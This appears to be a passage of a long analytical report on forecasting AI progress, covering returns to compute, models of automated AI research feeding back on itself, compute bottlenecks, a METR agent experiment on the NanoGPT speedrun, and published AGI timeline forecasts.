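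| 80% success required (5.5 times shorter) | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 5.1 years |
| Real work harder than tests (10 times shorter) | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.8 years |

When compute grows quickly, a tenfold error in the starting point delays the date by only two years. When it grows 1.4-fold a year, all three corrections together move the date for a work-year horizon from 2040 to 2055. Together they probably count some of the same difficulty more than once, since Naam's data from OpenAI are already measured at 80% success. If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as he claims, the correction would have to increase over time, so adding a fixed number of years would not be enough.

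### Research done by AI

None of these dates include any speed-up from AI doing the research. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so adding AI researchers without adding compute would not speed up progress. Their version with human researchers also leaves out this speed-up, because it bases workforce growth on OpenAI's past hiring. They say the model fails once AI can speed up its own development without more compute.

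Some evidence suggests that this has begun. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

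## Whether automating AI research escapes the limit

Slow growth in compute may matter less if AI systems do the research. Better algorithms make these systems more capable and let them run on less compute, and the systems then find further improvements. A standard economic model of research shows when this feedback speeds up progress and when it fades, even with a fixed number of chips.

### The feedback equation

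When AI does the research, progress speeds up only if each doubling of its efficiency needs less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months if the pattern continues.

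The general version is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, with total research effort R in place of compute for experiments:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·R^λ

Algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a rate of θ·R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort and θ is a constant. As before, λ reflects how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The outcome therefore depends on how R changes as A grows.

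The two solutions below are original derivations. They hold hardware fixed and start from A = 1 and R = 1, so θ is the initial growth rate.

First, let effort be a power of efficiency, R = A^γ. (This γ is not the horizon exponent of the previous section.) The growth rate is then θ·A^(λγ−β), which rises with A if λγ exceeds β. Writing s for λγ − β, the solution is:

A = (1 − sθt)^(−1/s)

If s is positive, A becomes infinite at time 1/(sθ), though it would reach physical limits first. If s is zero, A grows exponentially. If s is negative, A's percentage growth rate keeps falling, and A eventually grows as a power of time.

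Now let effort grow only logarithmically, R = 1 + ln A. The growth rate is θ·(1 + ln A)^λ/A^β. Any positive power of A eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, so for every β above zero the growth rate falls towards zero, however large λ is. After a long time, the solution is approximately:

A ≈ (βθt)^(1/β)·(1 + ln A)^(λ/β)

This is a power of time multiplied by a slowly growing factor. If λ is larger than β, progress can still accelerate briefly, until ln A reaches λ/β − 1.

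The table uses β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, with an initial growth rate that would double A in a year if it continued.

| How research effort grows | Time for A to reach 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to A | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 6.8 years |
| As the square root of A | 4.0 years | 17.5 years | 67 years |
| As 1 + ln A | 3.6 years | 27 years | 490 years |
| Not at all | 6.2 years | 88 years | 2,900 years |

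If effort grows logarithmically, the acceleration ends when A reaches about 1.5. But the first tenfold gain comes slightly sooner than with the square-root relationship, so it might not be possible to tell from early data which relationship holds.

If effort is proportional to A, progress accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r from the history of several kinds of software. Its best data come from the chess engine Stockfish and give an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For computer vision, Forethought reports a median of 1.4 from Epoch's analysis, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The medians for three other fields range from 1.1 to 3.5.

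Outside chess, each estimate relies on a single average growth rate and measures research effort by the number of authors. The estimates therefore attribute to research effort any progress that came from the authors' growing supply of compute. If hardware were fixed, r could be lower.

### More copies and better copies

The main reply to the logarithmic case is that AI researchers can increase in number as well as in skill. Suppose each copy of an AI researcher improves only as 1 + ln A, but the same chips can run A times as many copies. Total effort then grows as A·(1 + ln A), slightly faster than A. Progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1, even though each copy improves slowly.

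Epoch AI describes a stronger effect in an analysis of the trade-off between training and inference compute. Running twice as many copies doubles output, and each tenfold increase in training compute can replace c tenfold increases in inference compute, with c somewhere around 1. Output is then proportional to I·T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch applies this to buying more chips, but better software could have the same effect. If an algorithm doubles the efficiency of both training and inference, output rises about fourfold, so γ is about 2 and r only needs to exceed one half. This can't continue indefinitely because the trade-off works over only a few orders of magnitude.

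Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could, from the start, run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. But the first systems able to replace researchers might have to reason at great length. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

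Extra copies also can't do the research tasks that only humans can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. In the model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research work, and separately reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Both changes are needed, because greater efficiency alone leaves the human tasks as the bottleneck, while automating more tasks without it spreads the same supply of AI work across more of them.

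Even fully capable copies might duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. A λ below 1 accounts for some of this. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts must also consider how quickly technology improves our ability to do research in parallel. Epoch still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence incomplete, especially on timing.

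### Experiments on a fixed supply of chips

The stronger objection to relying on more copies is that AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula that economists use for production:

Y = (α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, all set to 1 today. The constant α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ).

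One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing corresponds to ρ = −0.4. With that value and equal weight on the two inputs, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), so even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about 5.7 times as fast as today.

The next table keeps the weights equal and varies ρ.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
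|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. If a developer spends efficiently, α is compute's share of its research spending. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling would be 32 if that share were a quarter, but only 2.8 if it were two-thirds. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress would slow again after approaching the ceiling, and A would then grow as a power of time, as it does when effort is constant.

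If ρ is zero, there is no ceiling, but compute still matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a ρ of zero for technology in general and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, based on its share of research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed and cognitive labour grows in proportion to A, then γ is 0.7, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1.43, which is just above the median estimate for computer vision.

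Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best employee, instead of the median one, would speed up progress sixfold. Over longer periods, firms also reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, which weakens the bottleneck.

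A more fundamental objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so total effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

Automating AI research escapes the limit only if small experiments remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas in runs nearly as large as the final training run, a fixed supply of chips allows only a fixed number of tests. Forethought answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

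Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suspects that this overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. A test on dozens or hundreds of modern chips is small for a leading lab but would have been enormous a few years ago. He and his colleagues tested improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, whereas published estimates of the Transformer's gain at large scale range from 10 to 50 times. This agrees with the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest gains depend on scale. But Josephson's team relied partly on the literature to decide which improvements need large amounts of compute, and did not test them across a range of sizes.

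*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute from how AI companies responded to changes in their relative prices. The baseline model implies that the two are strong substitutes, so compute would not be a hard bottleneck. An alternative model assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, and gives an elasticity of substitution of about zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about experiments, and the data cannot yet settle which is right.

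A review from September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also finds it unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. The labs could test this by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes. Until someone runs that test, a worst case can reasonably assume a low ceiling. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

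### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, also tries to measure the feedback. It multiplies three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product exceeds 1.

For the returns to research, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch's index, which rises across models by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

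By this calculation, logarithmic returns on the index would prevent an acceleration if each point adds the same amount of research effort, because effort then grows as the logarithm of A and progress eventually slows. If each point instead raises effort by the same percentage, effort is a power of A. For a small increase p per point, γ is about 6.5p. The straight line on Epoch's chart fits both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether an acceleration is possible.

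Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point currently raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. That would make γ about 0.6 in the feedback equation, but an r of 1 requires γ to exceed 1.

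The true figure could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and in METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2–4% per point. The threshold may also be too low, because the slope of 6.5 comes from comparing models whose algorithms improved along with their compute. The Llama families suggest about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would raise the threshold to about 26%.

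But an average since early 2025 could understate the effect of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The September 2026 review agrees that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but says newer systems are probably approaching it.

Another way to estimate the effect is from the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Under a simple production model, the effect per point is that share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which comes from older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference. For the effect to reach 15%, running AI would have to take up between half and all of research spending. The labs don't publish this share.

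Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also warn that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. That would speed up measured efficiency gains without bringing AGI much closer.

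### What extra spending on agents buys

METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun to test how much research AI agents can do alone. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour.

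METR then had six models work on the March 2026 record, with budgets of up to $10,000 for inference and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have cut it by about 4%. The agents matched the human rate only up to a budget of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

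Cunningham and colleagues say that the agents' results roughly level off at a spend in the low thousands of dollars. METR describes the newer models' gains as continuing roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the budget adds a similar improvement. Either pattern counts against the idea that running more copies can make up for slow improvement in each one.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the pattern by comparing agents to robots that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. A second robot adds little once the first has picked everything within reach. In a forum post on the paper's model, they roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by the equivalent of about a month of professional work before they stopped making progress. A stronger AI model would reach higher branches, so each generation would bring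 a one-time jump. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, adds that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

The experiment probably underestimates agents in some ways. METR analysed one long run per model and thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Agents had also already found some of the easy improvements, and METR counted four recent records credited to AI by April 2026. The estimate of human costs is also very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 matches them up to a budget of $14,400. METR tested agents working alone, so people working with agents might do much better.

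The contest also provides a rare estimate of β. The human labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β near zero. If this pattern continued, even logarithmic growth in effort would make progress accelerate. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

### What the laboratories report

The labs' own figures suggest a much larger role for AI, but most of them measure use or opinion, not progress. METR and Cunningham and colleagues give these results:

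| What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers' productivity with AI | about 4 times higher | Anthropic, by asking its staff |
| Technical workers' productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times higher | METR, by asking the workers |
| Code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions in which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
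| Share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding | 100 times higher after six months | OpenAI |

Code output can rise eightfold without research speeding up nearly as much, because writing code is only part of research and more code isn't always better. The 100-fold increase shows that OpenAI finds AI useful in research, but the increase may have started from a tiny share. In Anthropic's survey, only 4 of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

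If AI were already speeding up research several times over, new models should be improving much faster. The near-doubling that METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data is uncertain and covers only well-defined tasks. The top score on Epoch's index has risen at a roughly steady pace since mid-2024, and the index's earlier speed-up came before coding agents were in wide use. Public data therefore do not yet show that automating research has lastingly doubled the pace of improvement.

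A bottleneck could explain why progress speeds up only modestly even when researchers become much more productive. In Forethought's example with ρ = −0.4, four times as much cognitive labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. If the productivity gains are overstated, that would explain the modest speedup equally well.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself could still bring AGI forward. In the previous section's scenario, compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress slowed too, and the time horizon took 14.3 years to reach a work-year. Suppose automated researchers instead kept algorithmic efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated for the past. With Whitfill and colleagues' horizon exponent of 0.454, the horizon would roughly double each year and reach a work-year in 6.7 years. But with their value of 0.95 for λ/β, total research effort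 would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year while the supply of chips grew only 1.4-fold.

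## What forecasters of automated AI research assume

Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 for AI that can take over AI research to 2050 for AGI on a demanding definition. Like Ord, the forecasters with the earliest dates expect each tenfold increase in compute to add a fixed amount of capability, and they don't assume unusually good returns on Epoch's index. They differ more on how capable AI must be to do research and how much it then speeds research up.

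### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Its model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

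| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates leave out any pause or government intervention.

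The AI Futures Project accounts for compute through Epoch's index, which it models as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. It estimates the score at which an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating AI companies' revenue, time horizons, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers).

Revenue at the leading company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, so the two figures imply that revenue rises in proportion to effective compute. Revenue therefore follows a power law in compute, even though the index rises only logarithmically. Ord's objection to OpenAI's charts applies here too, since the growing revenue may be paying for the compute.

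For uplift, the simplest version of the method assumes that U − 1 doubles at a constant interval, where U is the uplift. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

months = 5 · log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. Today's uplift is poorly known. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. The date moves to September 2027 if the starting uplift is 4 and to spring 2030 if it is 1.04. Lengthening the doubling time to ten months delays the date almost as much as starting from 1.04 does.

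The hard part of forecasting with time horizons is choosing the horizon that AI must reach. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, the lower requirement would be met about six months sooner. The project isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

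Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was roughly an hour and a quarter in February 2026. Reaching a 2,000-hour work-year from there would take 10.6 doublings, which at four months each would end in the second half of 2029. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, so he must have expected the doublings to get faster. A horizon that grows exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute follows a power law, and one that grows faster eventually outgrows every power law. The AI Futures Project says people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons grow, and that the answer can change the forecast date enormously. This is one reason its forecasters now give uplift the most weight.

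The AI Futures Project's model also assumes that growth in compute and human labour slows over time, which spreads the late dates over more years. Since August, the model has simulated the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm has no effect until the company trains a model with it. This change makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. The compute projections dated from December 2025, and Halstead expected more investment than they show.

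### The November revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They now focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

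The main cause was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they keep only the simulated futures that match this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman researcher moves earlier, to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the date later. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of these extends the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, and reaches the milestone by the end of 2027 even if automation brings no further acceleration.

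These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Matching simulations to a speed-up of 1.7 also treats a rough estimate as exact. METR's plausible range starts at 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be only about 1.2. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the low end would have been consistent with his forecast.

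Outsiders can't check which end is right. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Zvi adds that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported no strong diminishing returns, but readers would need that analysis to judge whether a compute shortage could stop the acceleration. The case for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

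Zvi thinks the revision is in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Other forecasts and their definitions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. In the same post, OpenAI said it had already reached an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The 2028 date is a company goal, with no probability and no published formula for returns to compute. A post titled *2027* on The Random Archivist, a personal blog, reports that OpenAI has since rated a newer model "High" for AI self-improvement, but this doesn't change the target.

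The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. A 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption becomes roughly 40% without it, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

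In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which has to pass a harder test, in October 2032. The difference in definition alone moves the expected date by about four years. The site combines individual predictions, so compute affects the forecasts only through each forecaster's own judgment.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his reasons for later dates is a compute shortage around 2028, which could also slow the development of better algorithms. He says nobody knows how fast AI will improve itself once research talent is plentiful and compute is scarce.

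Forecasters who share a definition and a model can still disagree. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts for the automated coder were over two years apart. The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to the parameters they chose, but the largest difference in their overall views is probably their intuition about how far today's coding agents are from the milestone. Their biggest difference about what happens after that milestone is how quickly they expect AI's research taste to improve. Neither difference is about whether returns to compute are logarithmic.

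### Ord's forecast of slowing

Ord explicitly forecasts diminishing returns. In his discussion with Tremlett and other readers, he estimated that compute scaling will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. Compute would still matter, but it would no longer largely determine how fast AI improves or which company leads. He gave no date for AGI. He expected companies to keep scaling pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference together, perhaps in a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2, with pre-training's share falling as good text runs out.

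Progress would slow but continue if training compute contributed half as much. Whitfill and colleagues' exponent implies that better algorithms multiply time horizons by about 1.8 a year, and that growth in training compute multiplies them by another 1.9. If compute's contribution halves on a logarithmic scale, the 1.9 becomes 1.4, and the doubling time lengthens from seven months to about nine. If the contribution from algorithms also halves, the doubling time lengthens to 14 months.

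Ben West asked whether steady progress through 2026 would count against this view. Ord replied that he expected progress to slow only a little that year and more from 2027, because reinforcement learning still had room to grow. Time horizons might also keep rising because METR's test is insensitive to cost. The forecast is therefore hard to refute with 2026 data and needs tests for later years.

Ord's view would gain support if Epoch's index rose more slowly in 2027 and 2028 while compute kept multiplying at its old rate, if horizons grew only when developers spent more on each task, or if gains stayed confined to work that a program can check. Equally fast gains at a constant cost per task would count against it, especially on work that models had not been trained for. The cleanest test would be to repeat Whitfill and colleagues' within-family comparison on newer models.

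If AI speeds up research on algorithms, overall progress could accelerate even while each extra unit of compute contributes less. METR's finding at Anthropic is therefore evidence against slow overall progress, but only weak evidence about Ord's narrower claim.

### Does the chance of AGI peak while compute is growing fast?

Some people who think AGI could arrive by about 2030 also argue that the wait could be long if it doesn't. Compute, research staff and the number of experiments are all growing quickly now, and none can keep growing this fast for long. The yearly chance of AGI should therefore be highest during this period and fall once growth slows.

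Suppose, for example, that AGI needs an unknown amount of effective compute, equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers cover 1.08 orders of magnitude each year. After two years, 3.84 remain, so the chance that AGI arrives in the third year, if it hasn't already, is 1.08/3.84, or 28%. If growth then drops to 1.5-fold a year, developers cover only 0.18 orders of magnitude of the remaining 2.76 in the fourth year, and the chance falls to 6%. These chances depend only on where the threshold lies and how fast developers approach it, so they are the same whether returns are logarithmic or follow a power law.

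The August forecasts for the automated coder can be converted into average yearly chances, assuming each time that it hasn't arrived yet:

| Forecaster | Between the 10% date and the median | Between the median and the 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 51% | 49% |
| Halstead | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | 20% | 4% |

Halstead's and Lifland's chances fall steeply. Kokotajlo's barely change, because he thinks the milestone will almost certainly arrive before a long slowdown in compute could matter. Alexander's dates for AGI imply a chance of about 6% a year both from 2027 to 2034 and from 2034 to 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians imply about 2% a year both before and after 2050, though combining them this way is rough. So that panel's late dates don't come from an expected peak followed by a slump.

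A falling yearly chance of AGI doesn't prove the compute argument either, because a forecaster who doesn't know how hard AGI is should become more pessimistic with every year it fails to arrive, even if compute growth never slows. Lifland also lengthened his forecast to allow for mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data.

The argument also has weaknesses. The threshold may depend on an idea that compute alone won't supply, such as a better way for models to keep learning on the job. More experiments would probably help find that idea, but the chance of reaching the threshold might then fall only gradually. Twelvefold growth in effective compute may overstate today's pace because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, so the present peak may be lower than the example suggests. If automated research can keep raising effective compute after growth in the chip supply slows, the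 peak could come later or not at all.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* has been more accurate on some measures than on others. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its scenario, and in August it raised this to 70–90%. But the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. Uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue was at 80% and later exceeded the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

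Adjusting a model's forecast by judgment has sometimes helped. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Lifland chose 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown errors, and in August 2026 he still thought his date looked better. The November revision made even 2030 look cautious, but no superhuman coder exists yet, so the question remains open.

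Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short, although horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast already looked too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

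Greenblatt's later mistake was underestimating how much horizons vary with the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that he had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now puts the gap at about 20 times, and thinks more than 100 is plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's, and he sees no sign that this gap is growing quickly. This estimate conflicts with Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data, although Naam says the same forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate".

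The Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. Forecasts of test results in 2026 also tended to be too low. *AI 2027*, however, expected AI to help programmers much sooner than it did. The late dates depend on a long slowdown in compute, and none of these forecasts has yet been tested under those conditions.
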